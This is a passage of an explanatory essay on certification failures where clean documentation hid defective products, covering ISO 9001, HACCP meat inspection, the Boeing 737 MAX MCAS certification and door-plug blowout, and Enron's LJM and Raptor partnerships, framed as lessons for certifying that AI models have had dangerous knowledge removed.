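# Certification failures where documented processes hid defective products, and their lessons for certifying AI knowledge removal

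## What does a certificate based on documented process claim?

A certificate is a formal assurance that a product meets some standard, for people who cannot easily check the product themselves, such as airline passengers or patients. The certifier may be a government regulator, an auditor or a private inspection body. Certifiers use two kinds of evidence. Product evidence comes from examining or testing the finished product, as when a laboratory cultures a sample of meat. Process evidence consists of records of how the maker designed, made or checked the product, such as procedures, logs and sign-offs.

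The best-known process certificate is ISO 9001, named after a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers a firm's quality system, meaning its documented procedures for producing goods that meet their specification. ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies audit the firms, and national accreditation bodies may in turn vouch for the certification bodies. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the accreditation bodies' association, explains what a customer may infer from the certificate. It says a certified organisation is expected to be one that "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". It also warns that the standard sets requirements for the management system, not for the products,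 and that the certificate does not mean anyone has certified the product itself. The customer therefore gets a prediction about products based on an examination of procedures. A general version for all management systems replaced the joint statement in 2019, according to IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019).

Such predictions have failed badly. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, auditors signed the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, drug agencies approved generic medicines on falsified data, and an inspection body certified the maker of the PIP breast implants. In each case the certifier had satisfactory records, but the product was not as described.

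The problem now arises for artificial intelligence too. A developer may want to assure a government that its model lacks some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more lethal. Knowledge removal can mean deleting material on the subject before training (data filtering) or changing the model afterward (unlearning). Outsiders cannot read all the training data, and a model that fails to answer a question may still contain the answer. The main evidence is therefore the developer's own account of how it removed the knowledge.

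### Why certifiers rely on records

Regulators test some products directly. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) gives the example of baby walkers. A published standard prescribes the tests, which include measuring the force that tips the walker when it hits an obstacle. The regulator runs them independently and is very unlikely to ask about the manufacturer's design reviews. For pacemaker software, however, regulators use generic standards for the development process. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, who are software engineers, find this strange and want certifiers to measure the software itself.

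The drug industry moved in the opposite direction, for reasons that deserve some respect. GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) recounts how a series of contaminations in large bottles of infusion fluid in the 1970s persuaded regulators and manufacturers that testing finished products was not enough. Part of the reason is that a sterility test uses up the bottle, so manufacturers cannot test every one. If one bottle in a thousand is contaminated, a random sample of twenty will miss the problem about 98 times in 100. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a guideline that defined process validation as establishing "documented evidence" that a process will consistently meet its specification (quoted in ISPE, 2016). The agency's later draft *Guidance for Industry* states as a principle that makers must build quality into a drug, because inspection and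 testing alone cannot adequately assure it.

Food raises the same difficulty. American meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that perishable goods sometimes have to ship before the results come back. Contamination also varies within a lot, so one sample may not represent the rest. There is no laboratory test of safe handling at chemical plants, where a defect appears only in use, possibly years later. The accidents that regulators fear there are also so rare that a clean history proves little.

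Regulators responded by requiring firms to plan how they would control hazards. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food safety scheme, a firm lists the hazards at each stage of production, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits and records what it did when something exceeded them. Inspectors review the plan and the records, and may also take samples. The firm does most of the analysis because it knows its plant better than visiting officials do.

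### From a clean file to a safe product

A certifier who passes a product on the strength of its file relies on a chain of four assumptions:

1. The record is true.
2. The maker followed the procedure.
3. The procedure yields a sound product.
4. "Sound" covers what matters in use.

Each can fail while the other three hold.

It is hard to tell from a record alone whether it is true. In the early years of HACCP, the FDA inspected fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspectors could only read paperwork. Sharlene Lassiter, a critic cited by Coglianese and Lazer, warned that firms had little reason not to falsify their records, particularly without protection for whistleblowers. A firm may also omit a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially one that is expensive to address, and this leaves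 no false entry to find. Regulators rely on the firm's plan because the firm knows its plant better than they do, but that knowledge also allows it to hide hazards.

A true record may not prove that the maker followed the procedure. A sign-off sheet may have real signatures and correct dates even though the people who signed it never did the check. Or the log may be accurate for the days it covers, but the work may have been done differently on other days. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator can confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration equipment by visiting occasionally, but may need to be there almost continuously to ensure that surfaces are kept clean, because some firms will clean them only while the regulator is present.

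The documented procedure can itself be inadequate. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44. In 42 of these the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were slightly less than 1% of all plants, so the proportion may not hold for the rest. A plant with an incomplete analysis can follow its plan exactly, log every temperature honestly and still ship contaminated meat, because the plan omits a hazard. The USDA staff at each plant could judge only whether it followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts.

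Engineers have often assumed that a product is sound if the procedure was followed. According to *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper on off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear power plants, the traditional approach took compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety. Kelly (2014) notes in *Software Certification* that some people still consider compliance with software standards sufficient, although the field has not agreed on the standards.

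The remaining assumption concerns the meaning of "sound", as the baby walkers illustrate. The early tests measured how easily a stationary walker tipped over, which was useless for predicting whether a baby would roll down an unprotected flight of stairs. Later versions of the standard included tests with the walker in motion. Canada eventually banned walkers altogether, concluding that the product was ill-conceived however well a firm made it. The walkers had passed real tests, so paperwork did not cause this failure. A certifier who tests products instead of relying on records no longer has to trust the maker's account, but still has to choose the right thing to test. Wassyng and colleagues concede that a focus on the product is no panacea.

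### Power's argument and the replies to it

*The Audit Society* (1999), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic critique of certification by records. It covers the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, mainly in Britain. Power argues that owners and ministers distrust the people they pay but cannot watch them, so they send in auditors. The auditors cannot watch everything either, so they turn to the organisation's controls, the steps meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a required approval. In a 1994 chapter with the same title, Power wrote that auditors come to inspect "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" instead of what the organisation does.

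According to Power, this has two consequences. Organisations reshape their work so that auditors can check it, and good performance comes to mean a good trail of documents. Audits also confer legitimacy regardless of what the auditors did, because outsiders seldom learn whether an audit succeeded. The usual response to a scandal is to commission more audits. Power still wrote in The Independent in 1994 that demanding audits were necessary to guard against fraud and waste, but objected to stretching a narrow idea of audit until it displaced other kinds of accountability.

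Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, is scathing about Power's argument. Maltby argues that Power never defines audit and so treats very different activities as one, even though some standards do separate electrical goods that electrocute people from those that do not. Maltby also finds Power's history thin, because the shareholders of some nineteenth-century companies chose auditors from among themselves and relied on the results. A study by Hood and colleagues of public sector management in eight countries, which Maltby cites, found no dramatic growth in the role of audit and even some decline. Maltby's most serious objection is that Power leaves out the investors and employees who would gain from audits that worked.

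Most of these objections concern how far auditing has spread and who resents it. They damage Power's picture of a whole society dominated by auditing, but do much less damage to the narrower claim that inspecting a system of controls is different from inspecting what the system is supposed to control. The narrower claim is the one that matters for certification.

Coglianese and Lazer offer a better reply, although they were not writing about Power. If a regulator can measure results easily, they argue, it should set a standard for results. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, neither method works well, and supervising the firm's own management may be the best option left. On this view, the turn to systems is a reasonable response to a measurement problem, and a critic has to name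 a workable alternative.

They also have some evidence that it works. After HACCP came in, USDA sampling found *Salmonella* roughly 10 to 60% less often in meat and poultry, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, and results from Massachusetts support that caution. The state, which requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to rely mainly on such strategies.

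The *Salmonella* figures came from testing meat. The HACCP files alone could not have shown whether HACCP reduced contamination. The reply to Power therefore justifies using process evidence where product tests are insufficient on their own, but it still requires some product tests to show that the process evidence has any value.

### How much a clean file proves

As a hypothetical example, suppose a certifier reads the files on 1,000 products, of which one in ten is defective. The file is clean, meaning it shows no visible fault, for 95% of the sound products and 80% of the defective ones.

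| Products | Sound | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| With a clean file | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| With a clean file and a passed test | 838 | 24 | 2.8% |
| With a passed test, file unread | 882 | 30 | 3.3% |

Finding clean files lowers the chance of a defect only from 10% to 8.6%. The reduction is small because clean files are almost as common among defective products (80%) as among sound ones (95%). A clean file therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by 80/95, or about 0.84. If clean files are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the chance of a defect stays at 10%, no matter how much documentation there is. This happens when a maker knows what certifiers look for and can produce the right papers for any product.

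A faulty file is more informative. Only 65 products have one, and 20 of those (31%) are defective. Reading files can therefore be a sensible way to choose which products to inspect more closely, even when a clean file is a poor reason to stop inspecting.

If an independent test passes 98% of sound products and 30% of defective ones, the chance of a defect drops to 2.8% among products that pass it and have a clean file. The test alone would bring the chance down to 3.3%, so the clean file contributes little to the reduction.

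The 2.8% figure assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that a defective product with a clean file is no more likely than any other defective product to pass the test. If all 30 of the defective products that pass the test also have clean files, the chance of a defect after both checks is 3.5%, and reading the files has gained the certifier nothing. This can easily happen if the maker picks the samples, or if the procedure's writers and the test's designers overlooked the same hazard. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* raises the equivalent problem for safety-critical software, where some engineers install several differently designed programs in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Rushby notes that such programs often fail together.

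## How did the Boeing 737 MAX pass certification with a dangerous flight control system?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that entered the market in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the new version in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, control software reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. This behavior was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every aircraft built to that design carried the same danger.

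The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen interviews. Its tone is often angry, but its history of the software largely matches the reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

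### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position relative to the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed.

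The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, which happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

Pilots could recover if they understood the problem. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain logged several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew had no record of what had worked.

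### Delegated certification at the FAA

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees grant approvals on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used some form of it for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. They do so because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and the FAA, for its part, does not have enough staff to check everything. The present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who check designs against FAA rules. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, known during the MAX project as authorised representatives. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw the unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes.

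The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The review panel also found that the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules, and handed over more as the project went on. The FAA at first kept the safety documents covering MCAS but later delegated those too.

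Before the 2005 scheme, the FAA appointed individual engineers as representatives, and they regularly spoke to a contact at the agency. Under the scheme, Boeing appointed and managed them, and a layer of Boeing managers and advisers passed their questions on to the FAA. This spared FAA specialists many inquiries but also left them less informed. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

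Supporters of delegation could point out that US airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House staff think this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not how well delegation would work for an unfamiliar system.

The FAA received warnings about its oversight before it certified the MAX in March 2017. In 2015 the inspector general found that FAA oversight of delegated work often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to rely more on audits after certification. They thought such audits were unlikely to find an unsafe design, and that by then many aircraft would already be carrying passengers.

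### How MCAS grew while its file stayed the same

Boeing applied for certification in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The flight control system, MCAS, was then meant for extreme manoeuvres. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) explains that the FAA did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing indicated that it would seldom activate.

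In March 2016, during test flights, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed to meet an FAA requirement on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. The software could now operate in ordinary flight, and a false activation could do more harm. Boeing did not repeat its assessment of MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. It also did not submit certification documents on the change, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) recounts. The FAA's file therefore described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS than the one on the aircraft.

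Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to agree to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in a simulator. He had relied on the engineers' advice. His approval was authentic and correctly recorded, but anyone who took it as evidence that a senior engineer had considered these dangers would have been wrong.

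Some people at the FAA knew about the redesign. The agency's test pilots in Seattle took part in flights affected by the redesign but did not tell the other offices. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's finding that key FAA staff did not adequately understand when MCAS activated or what repeated false activations could do. Boeing had mentioned the redesign in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance.

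The safety assessment that Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA began asking detailed questions only in January 2019, after the first crash. Its reviewers concluded that an independent reader of the assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it interacted with other systems. Managers were still reviewing this conclusion when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never issued it in final form.

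Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer examination. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, acknowledged this mistake to the House committee in May 2019. The mistake was hard to correct during certification because the FAA used a system's classification to decide how closely to examine it, and it would have had to examine MCAS closely to see that the classification was too low.

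### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots quickly stopping a false activation of the flight control system. FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's hazard assessment treated a reaction time above ten seconds as potentially catastrophic.

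This single trial could not show how long a typical crew would need. But a test pilot is unlikely to be slower than the average airline pilot, so the result was reason enough to test more crews. Instead, Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents on MCAS requirements between 2015 and 2018 and kept the assumption.

A Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation safety describes a similar exercise that a whistleblower later ran with three crews. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it, and all three recovered the aircraft. The exercise cannot establish the reaction time on a MAX, because the sample was small and the simulator represented the older 737, which has no MCAS. However, it suggests that the test pilot's result was not an anomaly.

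After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its lifetime, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. The expected death rate, 2.68 per million flight hours, was about 27 times the agency's guideline. The MAX nevertheless kept flying until March 2019 while Boeing worked on the fix.

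### What Boeing's representatives did not pass on

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which representatives had important information but, as far as its staff could establish, did not share it with the FAA.

| Period | What the representatives knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification and training | One agreed to the plan |
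| 2015–2018 | A test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation | At least four knew, and none reported it |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and faulty sensor data could affect it | One raised both concerns inside Boeing |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One agreed to delay the repair until 2020 |

The 2016 concerns followed a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, and they described the combination that caused both crashes. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", without addressing the representative's question about whether pilots could cope. Another engineer separately asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser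 badly out of position.

Unlike MCAS, the faulty warning meant that aircraft did not match their certified design. The warning was part of that design, although the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety. When Boeing tested the software in July 2015, it missed that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017 but kept delivering aircraft, about 200 by the time of the Lion Air crash. The manual it supplied to Lion Air in 2018 described the warning as if it worked.

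Representatives had no general duty to report their concerns, and the House staff accept that they did not break a rule every time they stayed silent. In a reply quoted by DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the Democrats who led the House inquiry, the FAA's head later wrote that the agency had not investigated or taken action against individuals at Boeing. He cited the Justice Department's investigation and other reviews as the reason.

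### Boeing and the FAA followed the process

In its full audit, published in February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. It also found that weaknesses in FAA guidance and procedures had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

Politicians drew different conclusions from this. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General’s Boeing 737*, two senior House Republicans said that the process had worked as prescribed but relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation. The Democratic staff argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and crash twice in five months, the rules were badly flawed. Both groups accepted that compliance had not made the aircraft safe.

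The finding has limits, because the process left much to Boeing's judgment. The FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. A company can formally comply with a procedure like this while deciding how much the regulator sees. The review panel also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans affected by the redesign, which seems like poor practice even under permissive rules.

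The assumption that following the procedure yields a sound product failed most clearly of the four behind a clean file. The file was also out of date and incomplete, but even a certifier who had confirmed that every required step took place would have approved the aircraft.

### Why did the process miss it?

Concealment is the most obvious explanation. According to the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, calling MCAS a new function might increase the certification and training work. Boeing's lawyer told the House committee in 2020 that the meeting had only decided to keep the name MCAS. The staff replied that, according to the same minutes, Boeing would use the name only internally and describe the software externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing presented it as a modification of the older system, according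 to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

But Boeing did not conceal everything, and much of what it did conceal required no lie. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, and no rule required Boeing to disclose the ten-second result. Concealment is therefore not the whole explanation. Punishing dishonesty would not be enough to prevent another such case, because the next manufacturer could lawfully stay silent about the same things.

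Boeing had a commercial reason to want MCAS to attract little attention. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots train in a simulator before moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on one customer. Managers made avoiding simulator training a design objective. They kept a clock in a conference room counting down to project milestones, and in 2012 cut 2,000 hours from the planned retesting of the aircraft's electronics. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Whistleblowers quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document described unheeded warnings from specialist engineers.

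Such pressure is common in industry, however, and certification exists partly to withstand it. The pressure explains Boeing's motive but not why the FAA failed to notice the problem.

Some investigators therefore focus on Boeing's influence over the FAA. The House staff found several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists. On the MAX, at least 18 FAA officials thought the rudder cable needed more protection against debris from an exploding engine, but managers approved the design. In 2019 the FAA rejected the removal of lightning protection from the wings of another Boeing aircraft, the 787, and managers reversed that decision within a week. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation replied.

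These cases are disturbing, but MCAS was different. The FAA's specialists did not know enough to object to its reliance on one sensor, so there was no objection to overrule. Industry influence may have encouraged the FAA to delegate so much, but the evidence for that is more general than the evidence about the rudder cable.

The remaining explanation is that Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the original 737, which let it avoid some later safety rules and limited the review to the changes and the areas they affected. The FAA also excused Boeing, on grounds of cost and practicality, from installing a modern crew-alerting system that might have reduced the pilots' confusion. The inspector general found that FAA guidance did not properly address new technology in existing models and recommended updating the rule on changed products, but that recommendation remained open years later.

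A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation (2020) took a different view of how much this mattered. It asked many experts whether a completely new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that all of them said no. Its interviewees included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification and had some reason to defend the existing process. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called the conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate. The committee did accept that reviewers should consider how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and with the crew.

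A new certificate would probably have led to a broader review, especially of how pilots handle several alarms at once. But Boeing could still have classed MCAS as minor and withheld the simulator result. The best explanation combines the weak rules with the commercial motive. The rules let Boeing decide how important MCAS was, and hundreds of millions of dollars for Boeing depended on the answer. Delegation then removed many of the FAA engineers who might have questioned Boeing's decision. The review panel thought that fully informed FAA specialists would likely have seen that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. This is open to some doubt because the test pilots who knew about the redesign stayed silent, which shows that the information also had to reach people who could see its importance.

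### A test compromised by the company under test

The MAX was grounded for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA revised it. The FAA (2022) listed separate safety issues for MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, how far it could move the stabiliser, and its reliance on pilots to respond. This time pilot reactions were tested directly in simulators, which should have supplied the product evidence the original certification lacked.

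The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one official test of the revised aircraft. The test measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and at least one FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit in the interference. The committee relied largely on whistleblowers for its evidence. The FAA had left more than half of the chairman's requests for information unanswered or incomplete, and the committee said it could not determine how far such problems had affected the original certification. Its finding of interference does not show that the revised aircraft was unsafe.

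It is nonetheless a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace paperwork with testing. Reaction time is easy to influence because a pilot who knows which failure is coming will respond faster. A test gives independent evidence only if the company with an interest in the result cannot prepare the participants.

### The door plug and the missing record

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Issuing the airworthiness certificate is the last stage of production. The FAA used to delegate this task to Boeing, but took it back for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

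On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and had closed it without the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, though Boeing's procedures required it and a record would have led to an inspection when the plug went back.

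Here the written procedure was adequate, but the workers did not follow it. They never opened the record that would have exposed the lapse, so the work did not appear on a list of unfinished jobs. An auditor who read every record on the aircraft could have found them all in order.

The FAA took over issuing certificates for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, but this did not prevent the Alaska accident. The FAA's own staff cleared the aircraft because the cabin wall hid the fact that bolts were missing. In October 2024, the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

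### Alternating weeks

From 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft every other week, and issued them itself in the weeks between (FAA, 2025). It said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026, the FAA reported that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

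This comparison is better evidence than a review of Boeing's procedures would have been. Boeing and the FAA were certifying aircraft from the same production system over the same period, so a large difference in their results would have suggested that one of them was missing defects or letting them through. But Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for, and the FAA's announcement did not give the number of aircraft or findings.

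Rare defects also make it hard to compare the two parties' findings. Suppose each party certifies 300 aircraft and one aircraft in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden defect. There is about a 55% chance (0.999^600) that neither group contains a defective aircraft, and the findings would then look alike even if one party was much better at catching the defect. They would also look alike if neither party could find it, as with the bolts on the Alaska aircraft.

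The comparison could not have revealed a design flaw such as MCAS, however many aircraft it covered. Inspectors at this stage check whether an aircraft matches the approved design and is in condition to fly. The original MCAS was part of the approved design, so a correctly built MAX would have passed in both Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. But the sensor warning that did not work was missing from aircraft that should have had it, and either party could have found that fault by checking whether the warning came on.

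## Why did Enron's controls and its auditor not expose the hidden losses?

In an audit, the product is the company's accounts, which the auditor certifies to investors as fair. Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest publicly traded company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year, although they overstated its profits and understated its debts.

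Many of the false figures came from deals with two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, which Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and managed from 1999. The fullest early account is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually called the Powers Report. The three were a committee of Enron's board and could not compel witnesses to testify. Fastow declined to answer most of their questions, and Enron's auditor, Andersen, let them see only some of its working papers. Winokur had sat on the board's finance committee at the time of the deals, so only the other two judged the board's conduct. Andersen dismissed the investigation as a "self-review" in a statement printed by Accountancy Age (*Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002).

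### How a partnership could hide a loss

Enron held stakes in other companies and recorded changes in their value as profits or losses every quarter. By 2000 it had booked large gains and did not want to report losses if prices fell. Companies normally guard against this with a hedge, a contract in which an outsider takes on the risk for a fee. Many of Enron's stakes were so large and hard to sell that no outsider would hedge them, so Enron created its own counterparties for these contracts.

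Accounting rules allowed a company to treat a "special purpose entity", a business created for a particular task, as independent on two conditions. An outside owner had to control it, and that owner had to keep at risk an investment worth at least 3% of its assets. LJM2 supplied the outside money for four such entities, known as the Raptors. The first worked like this in 2000:

1. Enron gave the entity its own shares, and rights to more, with a market value of about $537 million. Because the entity could not sell them for three years, Enron valued them at about 35% less, a discount of $187 million.
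2. LJM2 invested $30 million. Enron added this to the discount and calculated that the entity could absorb losses of $217 million.
3. Enron paid the entity $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's own share price fell sharply.
4. The entity paid LJM2 $41 million, so LJM2 had its $30 million back and a profit of $11 million.
5. The entity agreed to pay Enron for any fall in the value of investments worth about $734 million.

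Enron could now record a gain to match each loss. One of the investments was in Avici Systems, whose shares peaked at $162.50 on 3 August 2000 and had fallen to $95 by the end of September. Documents from the time indicate that Enron and Fastow agreed on the hedge in mid-September but dated it 3 August. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses on Avici, compared with almost none under the true date.

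The entity had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so Enron had in effect insured itself. Powers and colleagues calculated that, without the Raptors, Enron would have reported pre-tax earnings of $429 million for the five quarters to September 2001, instead of the $1.5 billion it reported before the cost of closing them. In the last quarter of 2000, the Raptors turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

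LJM also bought assets that Enron wanted off its balance sheet at the end of a reporting period. On 21 December 1999, LJM2 paid $30 million for most of a company building a power plant in Poland, and Enron recorded a gain of about $16 million. Three months later, Enron and an affiliated partnership bought LJM2 out for $31.9 million. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it sold to the LJM partnerships in late 1999. Another partnership, Chewco, run by one of Fastow's subordinates, kept a large amount of debt out of Enron's accounts. When Enron corrected its treatment of Chewco and LJM1, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

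### The controls on paper and in use

Enron's board knew that Fastow would be on both sides of these deals. It approved the arrangement because it believed controls would keep the terms fair to Enron, and it added more controls over time.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, review and approve every deal | Neither had a procedure for identifying all the deals, and some of the buybacks apparently never reached them |
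| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, also approves every deal | His signature is missing from many approval sheets |
| Staff complete an approval sheet for each deal | Some sheets are missing or unsigned, and staff completed others after the deal had closed |
| Enron's negotiators do not report to Fastow | In at least 13 deals they did |
| The board's audit committee reviews all the deals once a year | The reviews were brief, and the lists of deals were incomplete |
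| A board committee reviews Fastow's income from LJM | Nobody asked him for the figure until October 2001 |

The approval sheets came with the compliance boxes already ticked, so an executive only had to sign. Causey told the investigators that he mainly checked whether the right people in the business units had signed, so his own signature added little to theirs. The closing documents for the first Raptor were dated 18 April 2000, but executives signed the approval papers between 22 May and 12 June. The investigators found no approval sheet for the third Raptor and no sign that the board had heard of the deal.

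These were failures to follow the procedure, but Powers and colleagues thought its design was the more basic problem. The controls assumed that Enron was selling something and needed a fair price, whereas in the Raptors it was shifting a risk that it still bore. A reviewer could have confirmed that every price was fair without noticing that Enron had sold nothing. Causey was also a poor choice to review the transactions, because his own department had helped devise them.

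A review of Fastow's income might have revealed more. Directors believed he was earning modest sums for about three hours' work a week, but he made more than $30 million. Some witnesses said that asking him what he earned would have been intrusive. The investigators disagreed and suggested that the board could have asked for his tax return from the partnerships. The return would have given the board evidence of what the deals had actually produced, which the approval sheets did not contain.

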